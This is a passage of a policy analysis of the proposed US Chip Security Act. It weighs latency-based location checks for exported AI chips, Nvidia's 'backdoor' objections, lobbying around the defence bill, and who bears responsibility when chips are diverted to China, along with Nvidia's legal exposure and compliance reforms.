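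- The server is where its operator says it is, and nobody has tampered with it or its timer.
- No network carries the messages much faster than fibre does.

The last assumption matters least. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit in the Singapore example to 1,200 km and still exclude every place in China in the table. The first assumption matters most, because a determined buyer may have the chip in a laboratory for months. Under the June text, the department would estimate the cost of defeating such mechanisms on a large scale only in a later study of improvements, due two years after the act becomes law.

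The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). This corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply. Governments or companies would need servers near most data centres to get that precision everywhere. Checks in Singapore don't need it, but checks in Hanoi might, because the city is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would have to receive the reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

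The main advantage of pings over inspections is that a server can repeat them every day at almost no cost, so a chip that stops replying attracts attention long before the next inspection.

### Whether a location check is a backdoor

Nvidia's post begins with proposals for "kill switches" or built-in controls that could disable chips "without user knowledge and consent", which it compares to a car whose dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Almost everyone would dislike such a car, but a location ping can't disable a chip. It is more like the tracker that some insurers require in expensive cars, which the driver knows about and which isn't connected to the controls.

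The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location software would not have to be a backdoor, which is hidden and gives someone access, if its developers published the code and limited it to signing a number and sending a reply. The group adds that a chip would keep working normally even if someone moved it to another country. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* also noted, when Nvidia published its post, that the bill would not mandate kill switches.

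The Center goes too far when it cites Nvidia in support of its position. It quotes the company as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the word "optional", which begins Nvidia's sentence. A feature that the law requires isn't optional, and a customer who refused to run it might be unable to buy the chip. Nvidia's exception therefore doesn't clearly cover what the act requires.

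But making a feature compulsory doesn't make it a backdoor. Many countries require lorry drivers to use a device that records their hours, and this doesn't give the government a secret way into the lorry. Nvidia could still reasonably object that mandatory location software is intrusive or unfair to customers, but those objections are different from the security objection in its headline. Nvidia also weakened its position in November 2026, when it required neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can report a chip's location.

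### Whether attackers could exploit it

Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed the chip with strong encryption, and the government was to hold a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen to calls. Nvidia writes that researchers found fundamental flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, and that the mere existence of government access reduced users' confidence. The government later abandoned the programme.

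The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to three differences between the Clipper Chip and location pings. The Clipper Chip needed new hardware, while pings could be added with a software update. The Clipper Chip was designed to give access to the content of private conversations, while a ping reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. And the Clipper algorithm was secret, while Congress could read the department's unclassified reports. The second difference matters most, because someone who stole the government's Clipper keys could have listened to calls, while someone who broke into a ping server would mostly learn roughly where some chips were.

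In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published the best-known flaw in the Clipper system. It let users, including those the government wanted to monitor, keep the strong encryption while preventing the government from identifying the right key. A location mechanism required by the bill could fail in the same way if smugglers learned to fake the location data. BIS might then be worse off than before, because it would trust false results.

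Some security specialists share part of Nvidia's worry without calling location checks backdoors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, argued that location verification would create new vulnerabilities in American chips and could compromise the systems they power, including those of allied countries. The argument has some merit because any networked software can contain mistakes, and a mistake in software that runs on millions of chips could affect all their owners at once.

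The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that modern chips can already prove their identity to a remote server, and that adding location to this process would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". This is probably true of the hardware, but the software could still introduce vulnerabilities. The harm a bug could do depends mainly on what the program is allowed to do. A small program that can only sign and send data would be much less dangerous than one that can also install updates or change a machine's settings. Fleet Intelligence is already safer in one respect, because its agent can't change settings. Regulators could require the same limit for any location software, and let outside researchers examine the code before customers have to install it.

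A government record of the location and user of every advanced American chip abroad may be a bigger security risk than the pings, because it would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies would keep the location data and contact the authorities only when they had credible evidence of a problem. The June text doesn't guarantee that, because it lets the Secretary keep such a record and require companies to supply the information for it. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, since it would help with enforcement and perhaps one day with verifying a treaty. Inspectors would use the same information that spies would want, so the department would need a good plan for protecting it.

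### Whether customers would lose trust

Some evidence already supports Nvidia's last premise. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it was concerned that the H20 might contain features to track the chip's location or shut it down. Nvidia published its post a few days later, just after the Trump administration had said it would allow H20 sales to China again.

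The summons shows that the bill could damage Nvidia's business before becoming law. It also helps explain the post's absolute language. Nvidia was answering a Chinese regulator as well as American politicians, and "No spyware" was more reassuring than a careful distinction between location checks and kill switches would have been.

The summons is weak evidence about customers, though. The regulator published no proof of a backdoor, and the Chinese government had other reasons to raise doubts about the H20, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy fewer Nvidia products. A government with that aim can allege hidden features in a foreign chip whether or not the foreign government requires any. The regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 even though the United States had not mandated location checks.

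China also matters less to Nvidia's sales of advanced chips than it did then. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s there and had told investors not to expect revenue from China, although it still took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. The customers whose trust matters most for this bill are in places like Malaysia and the Gulf.

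Those customers may have reasonable concerns about privacy. Export Compliance Daily reports that some technology policy experts expected even a location requirement to raise major privacy concerns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chip operators already collect far more sensitive data, including power readings that could reveal when a company is training a model. This is a good answer to someone who objects to revealing which country a chip is in, but a weaker one to a company that collects power readings for its own use and doesn't want to share anything with a foreign government.

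Trade associations say that tracking requirements would make American chip companies less competitive. The Center argues that verification could have the opposite effect, because officials who can't tell where chips go have to either block sales to whole regions or accept smuggling, and better checks would let them approve more sales. The June text gives this argument some support, since it calls for the department to recommend ways to loosen the rules on where companies may export chips that have security mechanisms. But the recommendations might not be adopted, and a Malaysian company would have to accept the checks before knowing whether it would get anything in return.

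The experts quoted by Export Compliance Daily also worried that location checks could lead to more intrusive controls later. The bill's safeguards address this part of the trust argument least well, because a future Congress can change them. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the act, already plans to go further. Newsroom America reports that he will introduce a bill in the new year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, which must be verified before the chip could connect.

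A chip that won't connect without a valid licence comes much closer to what Nvidia warned about. Whoever issued the licences could disable a customer's chips by refusing to renew them, and an attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to do the same. Nvidia's post is therefore a better argument against Foster's next bill than against the one he is cosponsoring. A foreign buyer choosing hardware for the next five years could reasonably take Foster's plan into account, though the plan isn't evidence that Congress would pass such a law.

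### Whether Nvidia could comply

Foster also said, in an interview with MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do what the act required. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but when technical safeguards came up their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

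Eight months earlier, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, had opposed the bill, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster's account deserves some caution. It rests only on his memory of conversations that left no written record, and he wants the bill to pass. He also didn't say which method Nvidia's representatives had in mind, and "Of course we can do this" would be a much stronger claim about pings on every chip than about inspections. But Foster is a physicist who was working with the company on the technical questions, so he probably understood what he heard, and Nvidia did not deny his account.

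Other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and reports that working prototypes exist on H100s. Nvidia now offers customers a tool for showing BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. A smuggler might still be able to defeat such a system, but this evidence makes it hard to defend the claim that location verification is "infeasible".

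The association's statement and Foster's story could both be accurate, because the association speaks for many companies, and some of them may have chips that can't sign messages securely. The words "new" and "untested" are also easier to justify than "infeasible". A prototype shows that the method works when the owner cooperates, but nobody has published results from testing it on hundreds of thousands of chips, behind unreliable networks and with some owners who want it to fail.

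According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, trade associations have asked for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act takes effect. The fund points out that this demand is circular, because nobody can validate something on that scale without deploying it. It would be more reasonable to ask for a trial with a few large customers, followed by an open attempt to break the system. The department would have a year to write its rule, which is enough time to start such a trial. Nvidia's own requirement for cloud companies abroad could also supply useful data, such as how often honest customers fail a check.

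The associations also object that many data centres are air-gapped and so can't answer pings. They are right, but those sites can use inspections or company attestations instead. Connecting an air-gapped data centre to the internet for a location check would be a bad idea, and the act wouldn't require it.

If Foster's account is right, Nvidia let its trade association question the technology in public while telling a lawmaker in private that it would work. A company can think a rule is feasible and still oppose it, so this wasn't necessarily dishonest. But members of Congress who heard only the association's view would have misunderstood what Nvidia's engineers thought. Foster says he didn't ask why the company wasn't adopting the tools voluntarily. The answer might have shown whether its real objection was about cost, customers or China.

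### The votes, the lobbying and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists the official action as a recorded vote of 42 to 0, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that a country exporting advanced AI chips needed confidence that the chips would not end up with the Chinese military.

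The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the act would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. The estimate doesn't include what chip companies and data centres would spend.

Supporters then tried to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That vote was largely along party lines and concerned $1.15 trillion of military spending, so it is almost no evidence of support for location checks, and the committee's 42 to 0 vote is much better evidence.

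The same month, lawmakers moved to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence package. China's government objected that such restrictions threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD lobbied the Trump administration that autumn to remove or soften the package's China chip provisions. Mills names the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, as one of the targets. It is less clear how much of this effort went into opposing location checks.

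At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight "my bill". According to Faisal's account, that bill was the Gain AI Act, which Nvidia helped to keep out of the previous year's defence package, with White House support. This shows that Nvidia can influence a defence bill, but the $5 million figure doesn't measure its spending against the Chip Security Act.

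Huang was more accommodating in his written statement for the same hearing. He wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". A company can say this about any law while lobbying against it, so the statement isn't an endorsement.

By then the politics had moved against Nvidia. Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls his endorsement significant. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. Warren also supports the bills and, according to Faisal, described the location requirement as a tag on every exported chip that would show which country it had gone to.

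Her summary is broader than the June text, which covers only AI chips for data centres and doesn't require a tag on the chip. But it accurately conveys how little precision the policy needs.

On the day of the hearing, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the programme that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

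As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill but had not released the bill. The Act's final wording could still differ from the June text on the points that matter most to Nvidia, such as whether companies must report failed checks and whether Commerce may keep a record of every chip.

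## Who should answer for a diverted chip

The Chip Security Act would impose new duties on companies that export AI chips. Whether those duties are fair depends partly on how responsible Nvidia is for chips that other companies send to China. People disagree about this, often because they mean different things by "responsible".

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose that in 2025 a server maker sold 50 H100 servers to a new company in Penang, Malaysia. The company's director lied about who would use them, and paid a freight firm to take them to Shenzhen under false papers. This raises at least four questions:

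- Who caused the diversion? The director did, with the freight firm's help. It couldn't have happened without Nvidia's chips, but it also couldn't have happened without TSMC's factories, and nobody blames TSMC.
- Who broke the law? The director's company did, because it sent the servers to China without a licence. The sale to Penang needed no licence at the time, so the server maker and Nvidia broke the law only if they had knowledge of the plan, in BIS's broad sense.
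- Who failed to take reasonable care? The server maker did, if it never asked how a new company could afford 50 servers. But a careful seller can still fall for a good lie, and a careless one can be lucky.
- Who could most easily have prevented it? This may be someone who did nothing wrong. Drivers cause most car crashes, but governments make carmakers fit seat belts because carmakers can do it cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that there are good reasons to put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

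Huang was mainly answering the question about the law when he told senators that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. Warren's letter of June 2026 was about care, since she asked whether Nvidia's directors had ever examined its export compliance. Supporters of location checks are talking about prevention, which is a third question, so all three could be right.

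Two members of Trump's cabinet also seemed to contradict each other within a month. On 15 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if Nvidia were a bank with this compliance record, its regulator would already have moved in and "a lot of the executives would be removed" (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*). On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche called Nvidia "a good corporate citizen" (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*).

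Bessent and Blanche were using different standards. American banks have a legal duty to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones, and government examiners check that they do. Chipmakers have no equivalent duty. Bessent's comparison with banks is therefore unfair as a description of Nvidia's legal duties, but it is a reasonable argument for changing the law. Blanche's standard was much lower, and a company could meet it with a compliance programme that works badly. He said a good corporate citizen gives the government information when it needs it and has an export compliance programme in place.

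### The case for Nvidia

Nvidia says it obeys the rules and did not knowingly supply anyone who was diverting chips. It says it sells mostly to other companies, which build, resell or rent out the computers. Huang added in his written statement that smuggling is "too complex" for one company to stop, and asked for industry and government to work together.

The best argument for this position is that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which sales are too risky. If Nvidia had to refuse every lawful customer that looked suspicious, some honest companies in Malaysia would lose access to chips without a hearing or an appeal. Those with Chinese founders or investors would probably suffer most. Nvidia also can't search a warehouse, question a witness under oath or read a company's bank records, all of which investigators can do with the right legal authority.

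Server makers and distributors are usually closer to the end user than Nvidia is. If Dell sells a server to a hospital in Jakarta, Dell's staff may have visited the hospital, while Nvidia's staff may know only its name, so it makes sense for Dell to do most of the checking.

These arguments are much stronger evidence that Nvidia didn't cause diversion or break the law than that it took enough care. On care, Huang conceded in his own statement that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". The US government had been restricting Nvidia's sales to China since August 2022, so he had plenty of reason to think about how China might try to get the chips.

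### The case against Nvidia

Critics reply that Nvidia profits from the sale, has the best information about where its chips go, and has reasons not to look too closely.

Nvidia's profit from diverted chips is a weak reason on its own to hold it responsible. TSMC, server makers and freight companies also earn money from chips that end up in China, which isn't a fault if they acted properly. But Nvidia's profits do matter to who should pay for prevention, because a company of its size can afford to send people to count servers.

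The argument about information is better. If a buyer orders 60 servers from each of three server makers, each maker sees a medium-sized customer. Nvidia usually learns who buys from server makers, so it could add up the orders and see a customer with 180 servers. No other company can do this across the whole market. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia reportedly gave US officials a figure that left out 50,000 chips bought through its partners, which shows both the value of such a total and how badly Nvidia could get it wrong. A smuggler could still defeat this method by giving each server maker a different company name.

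The law gives Nvidia a reason not to investigate its customers. A company that finds good evidence of diversion has knowledge of it and must stop selling to that customer, but one that never investigates may be able to keep selling legally, as long as nobody can show that it wilfully avoided the facts. A standard based on what a reasonable exporter would have noticed would remove much of this advantage.

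Nvidia can answer that it did investigate Megaspeed. According to Mollman, Huang said at the December hearing that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company after inspections of its data centres, where staff got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Stopping sales was the right response. But a customer that appears to hide boxes from its supplier is a serious warning sign, and Huang's account casts doubt on Nvidia's later assurance to the press, in November 2025, that its checks had found everything in place.

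Nvidia has also argued that illicit trade is bad for its business, which would give it a reason to look harder for diversion. This turned out to be right in November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nvidia now faces more restrictions in a region where it had been selling freely. But a threat that might arrive in three years has little influence on a sales team with a quarterly target.

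A chipmaker's duty of care is easiest to defend for its direct customers and for buyers named in its partners' orders, because it has useful information about them and can refuse further supply. The duty is much harder to defend for a stranger who buys a card years later.

### The government's share

Warren told the December hearing that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. The government had more legal power than Nvidia to stop diversion, and in several cases it had the same information.

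BIS is small for the job. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2025 to cover licences, rules and enforcement for everything from machine tools to AI chips. Nvidia takes in that much in under eight hours at its fiscal 2026 rate of sales. As late as 2025, BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. An agency this small has to rely heavily on companies' own checks, so it has a strong interest in making sure those checks are good.

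Money doesn't explain all of the government's choices. BIS left Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand out of its October 2023 rule. All three then appeared repeatedly in smuggling reports, but the licence requirement for them began only on 19 November 2026. The requirement doesn't apply to qualifying buyers with American head offices, though exporters have to report those shipments.

BIS didn't write the new rule, which it credited to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The White House may have lost confidence in the bureau, or it may have wanted a rule quickly while the scandal was in the news.

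The government also never put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Investigators sometimes avoid listing a suspect because it would alert them, but that reason carried little weight after BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025. Estrada reports that, according to Bessent, the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing the company for months, but "Commerce has the pen". Bessent had his own reasons to blame Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom he was criticising in public. The regulations let a committee from several departments add a company by majority vote, so the other departments could perhaps have forced a decision, although Commerce chairs that committee and publishes the list.

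Commerce's own investigators were also reportedly held back. *The New York Times* reported that work on Megaspeed stopped suddenly in late 2025, after Teter sent an email citing Kessler's permission. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), the use of their superior's name alarmed the agents, and some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case. YAC News, a less established outlet, reports in *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) that investigators then had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and that Commerce has not said who ordered this.

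Accounts of why the case moved to the Justice Department also differ:

- The newspaper's sources say officials moved it quickly to protect the investigation from any suggestion of undue influence.
- EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked for it.
- The two departments wrote in their joint statement that Justice took the lead after the June 2025 visit, and they mentioned neither Teter's email nor Kessler.

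All three could be true. The transfer is poor evidence that anyone was protecting Nvidia, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. An order to route contact with Nvidia through Kessler would be more troubling, since Nvidia had sales records the agents needed. Commerce officials deny any interference.

The departments also defended their record in the statement, which the Department of Justice published. They said that under Trump prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, and that penalties in export cases had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. The charges are good evidence that the government has not given up on enforcement. The penalties are weaker evidence because they cover every kind of export, and a few large settlements could account for the rise. Neither figure shows what happened inside the Megaspeed inquiry.

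If officials knew as much about Megaspeed as Nvidia did and told Nvidia it could keep selling to the company, it is harder to blame Nvidia for continuing. But the government's mistakes don't excuse Nvidia for anything that only Nvidia could have known, such as an accurate total of the chips Megaspeed had bought.

### Four cases

The table applies the questions about cause, law and prevention to four situations. Whether Nvidia took reasonable care depends more on the details.

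| Situation | Who caused a diversion | Who broke the law | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server maker's staff deceive inspectors | The staff and their buyers | The staff, and perhaps their employer | The server maker, with some help from Nvidia |
| A Malaysian cloud company rents chips to a Chinese company | Nobody, since no chip moved | Nobody, if the rental was lawful at the time | The government, by changing the rule |
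| A second owner sells old cards that reach China | The owner or a later broker | Whoever sent them there without a licence | The sellers and customs officers |
| Nvidia's engineers help a lawful customer that the US later restricts | Nobody | Nobody, if Nvidia stopped any help that then needed a licence | The government, by restricting the customer sooner |

Prosecutors accuse three people linked to Super Micro of something like the first case. American law can hold a company criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, so Super Micro may be liable too. Nvidia's responsibility is much smaller, because it had no particular reason to expect a large partner's senior staff to use dummy servers.

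But Nvidia's Blackwell chips support an identity check that a dummy server can't pass, so an inspector who ran it on each machine would find the dummies in minutes. The check wouldn't have worked for H200s, and it would have worked for Blackwell servers only if someone had insisted on it. Nvidia had much more reason to insist after March 2026, with people linked to a major partner facing charges.

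Rentals like the Malaysian one were generally lawful until November 2026, but critics often treat this gap in the rules as a crime. According to Hendrix, Scott's opening statement listed "remote access workarounds" alongside smuggling as ways to evade or violate the controls. Critics can reasonably dislike the gap, but Congress and BIS could have changed the rule, and a company that followed it did what they had asked.

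The same rental may now need a licence. The November rule covers advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in China. The cloud company is in the best position to comply because it signs the contract and sends the bill. Nvidia could reasonably ask its cloud customers to certify who their large tenants are, and could compare the answers with what its engineers see. Nvidia would still have trouble spotting a Chinese company that rented through a subsidiary in Dubai.

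Nvidia's defence is strongest for old cards. A university in Singapore might have bought A100s in 2021, when even a sale to China needed no licence. In 2026 it replaces them and sells the old ones to a local dealer, who ships them to Shenzhen. The controls still apply to resold cards, so the dealer breaks the law, even though the first sale was legal. Nvidia may not have spoken to the university for years and has never heard of the dealer. It could offer to buy back old cards, and server makers could do the same when they sell replacements, but that is more a good idea than an obligation. In December 2025, Nvidia claimed that even small second-hand sales face strict scrutiny, which suggested that it has more control over this market than it does.

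Nvidia's work with DeepSeek is the obvious model for the last case, though the US had not blacklisted DeepSeek by January 2026. Helping a customer use chips it lawfully owns is not diversion, and new restrictions don't make past help illegal. But a later restriction can undo very little of what engineers have already taught the customer.

Two questions remain about how careful Nvidia was: whether it looked at who the customer was before sending its engineers, and whether it told the government what they had seen. Nvidia's engineers could have noticed early that DeepSeek was getting unusually good results from its H800s. BIS would have found that useful, but the law didn't generally require Nvidia to report it. A duty to report surprising progress by Chinese customers might help export officials, but those customers would soon stop talking to Nvidia's engineers.

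### Nvidia's legal exposure

Blanche gave Nvidia its most favourable official statement on 6 December. He said the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Huang or the company, and that Nvidia had helped with investigations into others, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). He also said Nvidia was not a target of the Megaspeed case. But he added that prosecutors might learn something new the next week or month, and would charge anyone at Nvidia who had committed a crime, "whether it's their CEO or someone lower", as Ma reports.

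When Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November, Trump said the Justice Department had done "a pretty good investigation" and had exonerated him. But the department had opened no formal investigation of Huang, according to three people cited in Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Blanche had relied on the inquiries into Super Micro and Megaspeed. Nvidia had given investigators in those cases documents, interviews and data, and they had found no sign that Huang had knowingly sent sensitive technology to China.

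Blanche's statement is therefore real evidence in Nvidia's favour, because an inquiry into Megaspeed would probably find any incriminating messages Nvidia had sent it. The statement is less useful for judging sales to other customers, and it comes from an attorney general whose president had pushed for Huang's return. It also concerns crimes, but BIS can seek civil penalties without proving that anyone acted wilfully, and Blanche said that the adequacy of Nvidia's export controls was a question for Commerce.

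A fine would matter less to Nvidia than losing permission to export. In its annual report, Nvidia warned investors that violations could lead to "prohibitions on the conduct of our business", a passage Warren quoted in the letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia's licence applications are another risk, because misleading BIS in one is illegal. At the hearing, Warren questioned whether Nvidia's applications had accurately described the danger of Chinese military access. According to Mollman, Huang replied that the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That is a prediction, and a wrong prediction isn't necessarily a false statement, but it could be one if Nvidia had evidence of military demand and left it out.

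On 9 November a shareholder, Mark Kistenmacher, sued Nvidia and Jensen Huang, accusing them of failing to disclose Huang's relationship with Alice Huang and making false statements about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, according to Chan (2026), in *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit alleging investors were misled*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Investor Lawsuit Over Jensen Huang Disclosure Claims* (2026) adds that the complaint also challenges Nvidia's statements about diversion and Huang's description of the Megaspeed business as "normal".

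"Normal" is a vague word, and courts often refuse to treat vague reassurance as fraud. But the word is more misleading than usual if the speaker had an undisclosed personal relationship with an executive of the customer. Investors will also have to connect the statements to their losses. Nvidia's shares fell 4.3% on the day of the complaint, reducing its market value by about $190 billion. Some of that fall may have reflected worry about who would run the company, which has little to do with whether chips reached China.

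Kistenmacher's complaint, as Chan describes it, covers people who bought shares between 9 October and 8 November. Levine (2026), in *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*, describes a proposed class period that starts on 19 December 2024. Huang's Taipei remark of May 2025 falls only within the longer period. No court had certified a class by mid-November.

Other claims target the directors. Steve Schnipper, another shareholder, filed a derivative suit on 18 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026). In such a suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages. Schnipper alleges that Nvidia's filings were misleading, including the proxy statements it sends to shareholders before they vote. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes an investor's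 allegation that directors and executives made $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags.

Nvidia's directors also have a duty of oversight under the law of Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the central risks of the business or consciously ignore red flags. *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, a commentary by Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld (2026), illustrates the duty with two cases. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had no board system for overseeing food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes, and the resulting suit settled for $237.5 million.

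Nvidia differs from both companies because, as Estrada reports, its board's nominating and corporate governance committee already had explicit responsibility for trade compliance. That makes it hard to argue that the board had no system at all. It also means that Warren may have chosen the wrong committee in June when she sent her questions to the chair of the audit committee.

The claim that directors ignored red flags looks stronger. They could read about the Megaspeed investigation in October 2025, the Super Micro charges in March 2026 and a short seller's report on Alice Huang in May 2026. The claim will probably fail if the minutes show that they questioned management and asked for evidence, but it becomes much more serious if nobody raised the subject. Delaware courts require bad faith, which is much worse than poor judgement, so Tian goes too far in suggesting that directors can't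 rely on management even for risks that nobody could foresee.

Nvidia's independent directors have hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to run the board's own investigation. Nvidia has delayed filing its quarterly results with the securities regulator while it examines whether Huang's relationship led to any violation of US law. The directors relied on the White House's assurance and reinstated Huang before they had the answer. It was strange to reinstate him first, and a plaintiff's lawyer will certainly ask about it.

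### What the reforms could have changed

Nvidia announced four changes to its management in November 2026. The fairest way to judge them is by whether they would have made a difference in past cases, of which Megaspeed is the best documented.

A chief compliance officer could have made the most difference. As recently as May 2026, Nvidia told shareholders it had no such post. One person in overall charge could have connected the 2024 warnings with the size of Megaspeed's orders. That person could also have kept a single dated no-sell list and sent every addition to the server makers, which might have stopped some of the chips that reached Megaspeed in November 2025.

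The officer's independence is in doubt, though. Reuters' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026) reports that Nvidia first planned to run the role through a board committee, but announced after Huang's return that the officer would report to him and the board. Adrian Balfour, who founded the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that reporting to both is normal and that what matters is who can hire and fire the officer and set the pay. Megaspeed's lawyer met Huang in summer 2025. A compliance officer who owed the job to Huang would have found it awkward to question that meeting, and would have had no way of knowing about Huang's personal interest in the customer.

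The new vice president of global intelligence and national security could have investigated who was behind Megaspeed, a question the original customer check seems to have handled badly. Reporters later traced the company's Chinese origins, so a competent investigator at Nvidia might have done the same in 2023. Reuters reports that the FBI also briefed Nvidia's leaders at least twice on Chinese espionage methods, and someone in this job could have turned those general warnings into specific checks. But an intelligence officer can only advise unless Nvidia also gives them the power to stop a sale.

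On 17 November Nvidia announced a board committee for national security and export control. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, with Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as members. It will meet at least four times a year, sometimes without management, and hire outside experts. Such a committee could have asked in May 2025 what evidence supported Huang's public assurances. It could also have ordered an independent count of Megaspeed's chips instead of leaving managers to check their own customer.

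But a quarterly meeting is too slow to stop a shipment. The earlier committee already covered trade compliance, and Neal chaired it, so the change is partly one of emphasis. The outside experts may matter more than the new name, especially if they can choose which customers to examine and report to the directors without going through Huang.

Making the chief security officer report to Huang would probably have changed the least. In his statement, Huang links this change to physical security, cybersecurity and training, which mainly protect Nvidia's own buildings, networks and secrets. Those protections are worthwhile because foreign spies want to infiltrate Nvidia, but they wouldn't have helped anyone find a server in a Malaysian warehouse.

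None of the four changes would have done much to prevent the resale of old cards, and only the compliance officer would have had an obvious reason to demand signed replies from machines that might be dummies. Nvidia could also take some cheaper measures without appointing anyone. It could automatically tell server makers when it blocks a customer, and require executives to declare any personal connection to a customer and stay out of decisions about that customer.
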